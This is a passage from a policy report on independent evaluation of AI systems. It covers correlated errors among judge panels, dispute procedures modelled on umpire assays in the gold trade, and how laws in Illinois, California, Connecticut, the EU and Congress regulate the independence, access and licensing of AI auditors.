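A mixed panel is usually better than a larger one. When Hossain and colleagues added the five open models to six leading commercial ones, the panel's equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three commercial models in the table (93.3%), because the open models were individually much weaker. People may be a better source of variety. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on the same kind of material.

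Shared errors also make differences between systems look more certain than they are if each judge's vote is counted as independent evidence. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of responses would then count as 1,000 pieces of evidence. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system was significantly better when votes were counted this way, but not when each pair was counted once.

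A low average correlation does not guarantee a reliable panel. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that one group of judges was wrong together on 20% of the pairs. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would suggest that the judges had become more independent, but the panel's decisions became less reliable. Reading the shared errors is therefore useful, in addition to counting them.

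### Estimating error rates without known answers

Evaluators often have several verdicts on each case and no answer key. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each verifier's error rates from the verdicts alone. It works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each verifier with these guesses to estimate how often it misses unsafe cases and how often it wrongly flags safe ones. Estimate how common unsafe cases are in the same way.
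3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each case is unsafe, giving more weight to verifiers that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that verifier A is wrong 5% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, for both safe and unsafe cases, and that half of all cases are unsafe. A flags a case that B and C pass. The odds that it is unsafe are

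(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 2.0

or a probability of about 67%. A simple majority would have passed the case, but the method trusts A more than the other two combined.

The calculation multiplies the three terms because it assumes that the verifiers err independently on cases with the same true answer. When they don't, the method can count shared errors as accuracy. Suppose B and C are two products built on the same model and always return the same verdict, missing 30% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones. A works separately, missing 10% and wrongly flagging 5%. Because B and C always agree, the method can fit the data perfectly with error rates of zero for both. It would then estimate that A misses 16% of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 25% of safe ones, ranking A last although it is the most accurate of the three.

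Real panels are less extreme. On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time and a simple majority 72.0%. Dawid-Skene did slightly better than the majority on one other dataset and about the same on two more. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on known answers hardly helped, because weighting can't add information that none of the judges has.

The practical remedy is to include some cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 such cases to choose among voting rules. For the housing agent, caseworkers could decide the correct verdict on each of 100 rejection letters in advance and mix those letters in with the rest. This would show which verifiers make the same mistakes, although 100 letters are too few to measure rare errors well.

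### The umpire assay

The metals trade has a routine for settling disagreements between two verifiers who each have money at stake. When a mine sends unrefined gold to a refiner, both measure how much gold it contains. Their contract sets a splitting limit. If the two results (assays) differ by less than this limit, the parties use the average. If the results differ by more, an outside laboratory called the umpire analyzes another sample.

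According to 911Metallurgist's *Gold Refining Contract*, the parties choose the umpire beforehand, settle on the middle result, and usually charge the umpire's fee to the party whose result was further from the umpire's. Settling on the middle result discourages exaggeration. If the refiner reports 80.0% gold, the mine 80.4% and the umpire 80.1%, they settle on 80.1%, and the mine would have gained nothing by reporting 81%. Averaging is easier to exploit, because a party that shifts its result slightly in its own favor moves the settlement by half that amount, as long as the results stay within the limit for averaging.

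Contracts also guard against other problems that AI evaluators face:

- A contract quoted in The National Archives' *Westbrook Resources Ltd v Globe Metallurgical Inc*, an English court case, requires three sets of sealed samples, one each for the buyer and the seller and one in reserve.
- A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* rotates the umpire's work among agreed laboratories from one lot to the next, which makes it harder for either party to cultivate one of them.
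- Under another clause collected by Law Insider, a party that does not respond within 15 days has to accept the other's result unless there was fraud or an obvious error.

The splitting limit needs to match the accuracy of the measurement. In *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, Murray compared gold from two mines with the same owner and the same limit of 0.10%. One mine's gold contained much more arsenic and lead, which made repeated measurements vary about seven times as much. The parties sent 27% of its lots to an umpire, compared with 5% from the other mine. Murray calculated that if the limits were based on measurement error, the mine with more arsenic and lead would have a limit of 0.32%, and 8% of its lots would go to an umpire. The other mine would have a limit of 0.064%, and 12% of its lots would go to an umpire. He says that in practice the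 parties usually negotiate the limit as a commercial term.

Murray works for the refiner, Asahi, which won 80% of the umpire decisions involving one mine and 86% of those involving the other. He attributes this to Asahi's greater resources and specialization, and says it ran extra tests on 80% of the difficult lots. He may be right, but the same figures could also result from an umpire using methods closer to Asahi's. A developer with a large testing staff would have a similar advantage over a small evaluator.

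The precedent has a more basic limit. Gold content is a single number that a good laboratory can measure, so splitting the difference between two results is a fair settlement. Verdicts of "met" and "not met" have no midpoint, and splitting the difference would be a poor way to decide whether an agent wrongly rejects people.

### A procedure for disputed findings

Suppose Harbor reports that the housing agent wrongly rejects too many eligible applicants with poor English, and Summit reports that it meets the requirement. They have ruled out differences in version, claim, access, harness, scoring and pass mark. The dispute could then proceed as follows:

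1. Preserve both records. Each evaluator deposits its transcripts, test applications, grading instructions and settings with a neutral party, and nobody may replace them afterwards. The contractor and the laboratory keep the tested versions running. Umicore's *Guideline for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) warns customers that a settled lot is no longer available because the company has refined it. A laboratory that retires a model in the middle of a dispute destroys the evidence in much the same way.
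2. Rerun part of each test on the same version. Harbor runs a random sample of Summit's applications with Summit's tools, and Summit does the reverse. If each can reproduce the other's result, the cause lies in the tests or the judging, and neither evaluator made a careless error.
3. Exchange the evidence at the same time, so that neither side can adjust its account after reading the other's. Each then lists the cases it would now judge differently.
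4. Appoint a third verifier that took no part in the first round. It should judge the disputed letters without knowing who said what, mixed with letters on which Harbor and Summit agreed. Otherwise it could not discover that both were wrong.
5. Decide under a rule fixed beforehand. The third verifier may confirm either result, or find that the evidence supports neither.
6. Publish the decision with the losing side's reasons. If applicants later complain about the same kind of rejection, the agency will know where to look.

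The third verifier also needs its own methods. If it used the same language model as Summit to grade the letters, it would probably side with Summit for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar role for what they call a skilled panel, made up of one or more qualified evaluators who had no part in the original evaluation. The panel would see only the parts of the record relevant to the dispute, and unresolved issues would stay visible. The fund's reserve for repeat tests would pay for the panel's work. This is better than the metals trade's rule that the party whose result is furthest from the umpire's pays, because a small evaluator that risked a large bill would hesitate to dissent from a rich developer.

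A weakness of their design is that the fund administrator that assigned the first evaluator would also select the panel. An administrator embarrassed by a poor first choice might prefer a panel unlikely to overturn that evaluator's verdict. Selecting the panel by lottery would reduce this risk too.

### Disputes over access

Whether the laboratory must show its deletion logs depends on whether the evaluator needs them and whether showing them would harm anyone else. Someone with legal and security knowledge can answer those questions, probably within days. What the logs prove is a different dispute, which needs people who can interpret them.

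Kalkar and colleagues therefore treat disputes over access and findings differently. The arbitration authority would make final, legally binding rulings on access, while the panel on findings would only give an expert opinion. This makes sense because an evaluation cannot continue until somebody settles what the evaluator may see, but a binding ruling would not resolve uncertainty about a finding.

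The European Union's Digital Services Act has been cited as a precedent. Researchers who request data under the act must show that the data is necessary for their work and proportionate to it, and a platform that objects can propose other data or another means of access.

The arbitrator should rule on access to evidence before anyone knows the results. A developer that has seen a bad finding may claim that the evidence behind it was confidential, and an evaluator with a weak finding may keep demanding records in the hope of strengthening it. If new evidence is needed later, the request should go back to the arbitrator so that the parties don't bargain over it while disputing the finding.

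### What happens in the meantime

Some engineered systems have a safe state to fall back on when verifiers disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turned red if two separately written programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the wing flaps and slats disconnected if the outputs of its two programs differed, which was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for landing safely.

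A new housing agent also has a safe state, because caseworkers can keep handling applications by hand. The contractor loses income during the delay, but applicants also wait longer for rent assistance. If the agency has already dismissed the caseworkers, switching the agent off may do more harm than leaving it running.

| While the dispute continues | Who bears the cost | How someone could exploit it | Possible safeguard |
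|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment waits | The contractor, and applicants who would have benefited | An agency that wants to leave the contract, or a rival, keeps raising objections | The objector must identify the requirement and evidence; the objection lapses if it misses a deadline |
| Deployment goes ahead | Applicants harmed by a fault | The contractor delays the evidence while it collects fees | The adverse finding stands if the contractor misses a deadline |
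| Limited deployment | Mostly the agency, which pays for extra checks | The contractor lets the temporary arrangement become permanent | The permission expires on a fixed date |

Metals contracts use deadlines in this way. One clause in Law Insider's *Designation of Umpire Sample Clauses* gives either party 10 days to call for an umpire, after which the average becomes final. A deadline works best against the party that benefits from delay. It should pause while that party is waiting for something the other side controls, because otherwise the other side could win by withholding it.

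Limited deployment is often the best choice when the dispute concerns only one thing the agent does. Harbor and Summit disagree about wrongful rejections, so the agent could approve clear cases while a caseworker reviews every proposed rejection. Applicants would get most of the benefit of using the agent, and the disputed fault could not cause anyone to lose assistance. This would not work for a dispute about hidden instructions, because those cause wrongful approvals.

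If no such compromise exists, the agency should wait by default when the possible harm is irreversible, such as a leak of income records. When the harm is reversible, the agency can compare the benefits lost in each week of delay with the harm likely in each week of use. Under the error rates assumed earlier, a system with a split verdict had a 17% chance of being unsafe, so a split alone is not a strong reason to stop a useful system whose mistakes are easy to correct.

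### One lead evaluator or several

A single lead evaluator makes it clear who is responsible for the overall conclusion. When three organizations each test part of the housing agent, each may assume that another has checked what happens when the income database fails. Having a single lead also means the developer has fewer people to vet and accounts to protect. Kalkar and colleagues would allow evaluators to form a consortium or hire specialist subcontractors when no single one has enough expertise, provided that one lead organization remains accountable.

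But the lead's blind spots can become those of the whole evaluation. The lead can also tone down a specialist's warning, and a developer that wants a milder report needs to persuade only one organization. Charnock and colleagues expect that embedded assessments may need several evaluation organizations as they expand into broader and more technical subjects.

A second evaluator helps more when it works differently from the first. At the error rates used above, a pair misses 1.9% of unsafe systems if their misses have a correlation of 0.1, and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Evaluators may also take less care when they know that a colleague will check the same thing. If each missed more than about 32% of unsafe systems, the pair would miss more than one careful evaluator working alone, even if their errors were independent.

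A sensible compromise is to have one lead sign the report and take responsibility for what it covers, while each specialist writes its own verdict, which the lead may comment on but not change. For the requirements where a failure would do the most harm, the agency should also hire a second evaluator that chooses its own tests and reports separately. The second evaluator should not see the lead's results until it has submitted its own.

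## What laws and professional standards require

A buyer such as the housing agency can write independence rules into its contract. Developers that sell to the general public have no customer who can do this, so outsiders depend on laws, codes and professional standards. Several of these refer to an independent verification organization (IVO), an evaluator that a public body has designated or licensed. The entries below for Connecticut and Congress are based on Kalkar and colleagues.

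| Instrument | Status | Who or what is assessed | Compulsory? | Who decides who may evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk | For signatories, with exceptions | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Yes, every year | The developer |
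| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Any AI system or model | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No | The same agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 as a pilot | AI systems whose owners volunteer | No | Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five IVOs |
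| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | Yes, every six months | US Department of Commerce |

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of leading developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's and New York's laws on frontier developers only require them to describe how they use third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a self-described commitment, not an audit mandate.

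### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some companies to hire an outside auditor every year. The rule covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. Each company must comply from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

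An auditor counts as independent only if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other, and the developer does not make payment, or its amount, conditional on the audit's results. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The act does not define "financial interest". Shares presumably count, but a consulting contract might not, and the hope of being hired again next year almost certainly doesn't. The test also seems to cover the audit firm but not its staff, so a lead auditor could own $2 million of the developer's shares, and the firm would only have to disclose the conflict in its report.

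The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, not whether its models are safe. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so a developer could follow a lax framework and get a clean report.

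The act's strongest provision requires that the auditor receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the act requires the developer to publish. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The developer also controls publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows.

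DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The act does exempt unredacted audit reports held by state officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. But if a developer refuses to hand one over, officials would need authority from another law to demand it.

In May, while the bill was still in committee, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who may perform the audits. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that the state would be requiring private parties to make highly subjective judgments about safety. The enacted text resolves Curran's concern only partly, because no public body approves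 auditors before they start work.

### California

California regulates evaluators but does not require anyone to hire one. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant avoids "operational or management dependence" on the assessed party and its affiliates, and whether the applicant otherwise reaches its conclusions free from that party's control. The assessed party may pay the IVO reasonable market rates, but the payment terms may not depend on the result.

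These are matters for the agency to consider, so the exact test will not exist until the agency publishes its criteria. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but they will also help write the rules for their employers' future assessors.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 813 would have given evaluators much more power. Private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have started by presuming that a developer sued over a certified model had taken reasonable care, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Bodies applying to certify models would also have audited their own independence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft, *SB 813*. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but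 not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 contains the most detailed test of independence in any of these laws. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these rules for registered auditors:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie by itself.
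- It may not audit its own work, including any system or process that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- Nobody may audit a subject for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets auditors start negotiating for a job with the client within days of finishing an audit.

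Licensed accountants may follow their profession's own independence rules instead of those in AB 1405. Accountants have enforced such rules for much longer than AI evaluators have, but developed them mainly for other kinds of work. The exemption also covers AB 1405's requirement that the audit team have expertise in the subject, so the profession's general standard would determine how much an accounting firm must know about AI.

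A covered audit is one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. An evaluator whom a developer invites to test whether a model can help build a weapon apparently does not need to register if no state law requires the controls under test. Much of the work in this report's earlier examples would therefore not be covered.

### Europe, Connecticut and Congress

The European Union's voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to using qualified, independent external evaluators in addition to their own tests. A signatory may do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. Evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security, and must agree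 to protect commercial secrets.

The exception for a failed search is understandable because few evaluators are qualified, but it also gives a developer less reason to help the field grow. A public record of each search, with the reason for rejecting each applicant, would make the exception harder to abuse.

Connecticut's pilot is closer to what the housing agency needs, because approved IVOs will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. A company that passes can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient approved IVO.

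Under the FRONTIER AI Act (H.R. 9925), licensed independent verification organizations would verify that very large developers are reducing catastrophic risks. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give the licensing role to CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so its effect on Illinois's audit would depend on the final wording.

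### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) also reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

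Kalkar and colleagues treat the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation and warn that it could weaken independent verification. If a signatory chose and paid its external auditor, that auditor would have the same reasons to be lenient as any other auditor hired by the company it audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have named embedded assessors, but they did so under promises made before the accord, so these assessors may not be the accord's external auditors.

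### Professional standards

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, by Stosz and colleagues (2025), sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. It is stricter about individuals than Illinois's law, because it bars shareholders in the assessed company from taking part in the evaluation. But it is voluntary, so it cannot oblige a developer to admit an evaluator that meets it.

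*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing in either direction. It also proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

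| Level | What the audit offers | Whether it is feasible now |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies more on the company's information and speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet |
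| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

These levels are separate from licensing. A fully independent evaluator that saw little would still produce a low-level audit, and a licensed evaluator should not imply that it has ruled out deception. The proposal's many contributors include staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but their employers have an interest in how the market for audits develops.

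The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for organizations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are companies' procedures for managing AI. A certificate is evidence about those procedures, and a company with good procedures can still release a faulty agent.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, distinguishes three types of independence. A type A body is independent of the parties involved and takes no part in designing, making or supplying what it inspects. A type B body is a separate part of an organization and inspects only for that organization. A type C body belongs to an organization involved with the items it inspects, but may work for outsiders if it keeps inspection separate from its other activities. An outside evaluator of the housing agent would aim to be type A, while a testing team within the agency would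 be type B. If the contractor's testing department sold its services to other companies, it would be type C.

### The rules side by side

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer chooses | No rule on who chooses among IVOs | No rule on who chooses among registered auditors | Standard terms to prevent shopping |
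| Payment | Developer may pay; not tied to results | Assessed party may pay market rates; not tied to results | Reasonable pay allowed; no explicit ban on tying it to results | Urgent study of alternatives to payment by the audited company |
| Other services | No explicit rule | No explicit ban; financial ties must not affect judgment | No auditing of one's own work; no other business that would impair objectivity | Disclosure of financial relationships |
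| Staff conflicts | Disclosure in the report | IVO must identify and manage them | No job talks during the audit; 12-month limit on auditing one's former work | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access | No right of access; report must state material gaps | Deep and secure, in proportion to the level of assurance |
| Publication | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | No duty to publish assessments; IVO reports yearly on methods and changes in funding | Report goes to the client; no duty to publish | Public summary or redacted report; full report to the board and sometimes regulators |
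| Disputed findings | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | Company may correct factual errors |

All three state laws leave the choice of evaluator to the assessed party, and none sets up a pooled fund to pay for evaluations or an arbitrator for disputes over evidence. A law that combined Illinois's right of access with AB 1405's detailed conflict-of-interest rules would be better than either, because Illinois has few rules about conflicts and AB 1405 has no right of access.

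AB 1405 may not need an explicit ban on paying for a favorable result, because such a payment would surely be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. A ban would still be useful because the client and auditor could not argue that the payment was allowed.

### One evaluator under each set of rules

Suppose the agency pays the housing agent's evaluator, and the laboratory lets the evaluator use its model for free. Most of the rules concern ties to the assessed party, so whether the evaluator counts as independent depends on which party it is assessing, the contractor or the laboratory.

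If the evaluator assesses the contractor's agent, the Illinois audit rule does not apply, because the contractor has not trained a frontier model. The evaluator would probably qualify under SB 813, because it does not depend on the contractor or the contractor's affiliates. However, California's agency could adopt criteria that also cover ties to model providers and sponsors.

AB 1405 is broader, if the work counts as a covered audit. It requires an auditor to be independent of its client, and it bans ties to anyone, including the client, that would impair the auditor's objectivity. The evaluator might have to decline the work if the laboratory could withdraw the free use after a bad report, or if the agency had hinted that a good report would lead to a larger contract. An ordinary fixed fee from the agency would not disqualify the evaluator.

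If the evaluator instead performs the laboratory's annual audit in Illinois, the agency's fee is unlikely to matter. Free use of the model for the audit looks like the access the act requires the laboratory to provide. But if the evaluator can also use the model for unrelated research, that use is worth money to the evaluator, and a court would have to decide whether it is a financial interest.

SB 813's idea of operational dependence probably suits this problem better. Suppose the evaluator has a budget of $2 million a year and gets free use of the laboratory's model, which would otherwise cost $400,000. Paying for that use would take a fifth of the budget, so the agency could reasonably conclude that the evaluator depends on the laboratory. If the free use were worth $10,000, or if other laboratories offered an equivalent, the evaluator would have little to lose.

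Free use cannot automatically disqualify an evaluator under the European code, because the code calls for signatories to provide free access in some cases. In Connecticut, the evaluator would need approval from the Department of Consumer Protection, and under the FRONTIER AI Act, it would need a license from the Commerce Department to assess the laboratory. AEF-1's rule on shareholders would not exclude the evaluator, since neither free use nor a fee is a shareholding, but the evaluator should disclose both. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for disclosure of financial relationships.

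These laws mainly address the risk that a developer will influence its evaluator. They therefore raise few problems for an evaluator paid by the agency, even though the agency has announced the agent and wants it to pass. A rule for publicly funded projects should also name the program sponsor and the model provider, and require the evaluator to disclose what it receives from each.

### Whether to license evaluators

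Supporters of licensing expect it to make evaluators accountable. Almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and a bad auditor risks little except its reputation. With a public register, customers can check an auditor's methods and complain about its conduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment group, supported AB 1405 and SB 813 as complementary measures for this reason.

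The idea is also popular. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if AI advanced more slowly. In another survey, from Fathom, 67% had a positive impression of IVOs. That figure deserves more caution because ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813. Neither poll can show that licensing would improve evaluations.

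Licensing may also come too early. Third-party audits of AI systems were still new in 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Regulators would be licensing people to apply methods that nobody has fully validated. An early license could mislead buyers, so California's laws require the state to publish a statement that it does not endorse the registered auditors or, under SB 813, any AI system.

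Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation methods are still maturing. They propose that a regulator start with what it can already verify, such as an evaluator's expertise, conflict-of-interest declarations and written procedures, and add validated methods as they appear. This seems better than waiting, because conflicts of interest do not depend on the state of the science. But the first licenses should state plainly that the regulator has not validated the holder's tests.

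They themselves object that licensing, like embedded assessment, may serve developers, and that much of the legislation concerns only catastrophic risks. Illinois's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The housing agent could wrongly reject thousands of applicants without coming close to meeting that definition.

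As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model.

There is a reasonable case for starting with catastrophes. A company could not compensate the victims of a sufficiently large disaster, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent one. Customers and courts are more likely to correct ordinary failures. That second point is weaker for the housing agent, because a rejected applicant may never learn that the agent made a mistake and may not be able to afford a lawyer.

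The objection also applies much more to Illinois and the federal proposals than to California and Connecticut. California's SB 813 covers any AI system or model, and Connecticut's pilot concerns systems in use. But both are voluntary, so the companies with the worst systems can decline to take part.

Licensing could also weaken accountability by giving evaluators legal protection. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, so an evaluator could be sued for knowingly inventing results but not for carelessly leaving out a difficult test. Without any protection, however, small evaluators might refuse the riskiest and most useful work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests protecting only evaluators that follow established best practice, which would at least preserve the incentive to be careful.

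### Who would oversee the evaluators

Illinois has no body that accredits auditors or inspects their work. California's agency can investigate complaints about registered auditors and remove those that break the rules, after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for at least 10 years and may not retaliate against employees who report violations. But California's system depends largely on complaints, and a client that paid for a lenient report has no reason to complain.

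SB 813 adds procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The grounds the agency must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO must also report every year any changes to its governance and funding that affect its independence, so the agency may notice a new conflict without waiting for a complaint.

If CAISI, the federal body that tests models, also licensed evaluators, it could have a conflict of interest because it would be judging organizations whose findings might contradict its own. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar the body that oversees evaluators from performing evaluations.

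They would also license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that an expert on AI tutors could not automatically assess cyberattack tools. The oversight body would review samples of each evaluator's work. It would set deadlines for correcting minor problems and require evaluators to redo unsupported analyses at their own expense. After serious or repeated failures, an evaluator would receive no new assignments while the body reconsidered its designation. Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organizations that run such tests.

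The overseer could be a nonprofit instead of a government agency. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, which accredits engineering and computing degrees through expert review, published criteria and formal appeals. A nonprofit can pay more than a government office and is better protected from a change of administration. But it may come to depend on the evaluators it oversees, especially if their fees pay its staff.

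*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need final government approval. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board disciplines financial auditors. Specialists would make the technical decisions, while elected officials would keep some control over the standards. To be useful, the nonprofit would also need the power to demand unredacted reports and working papers, which Illinois has not clearly given to anyone.
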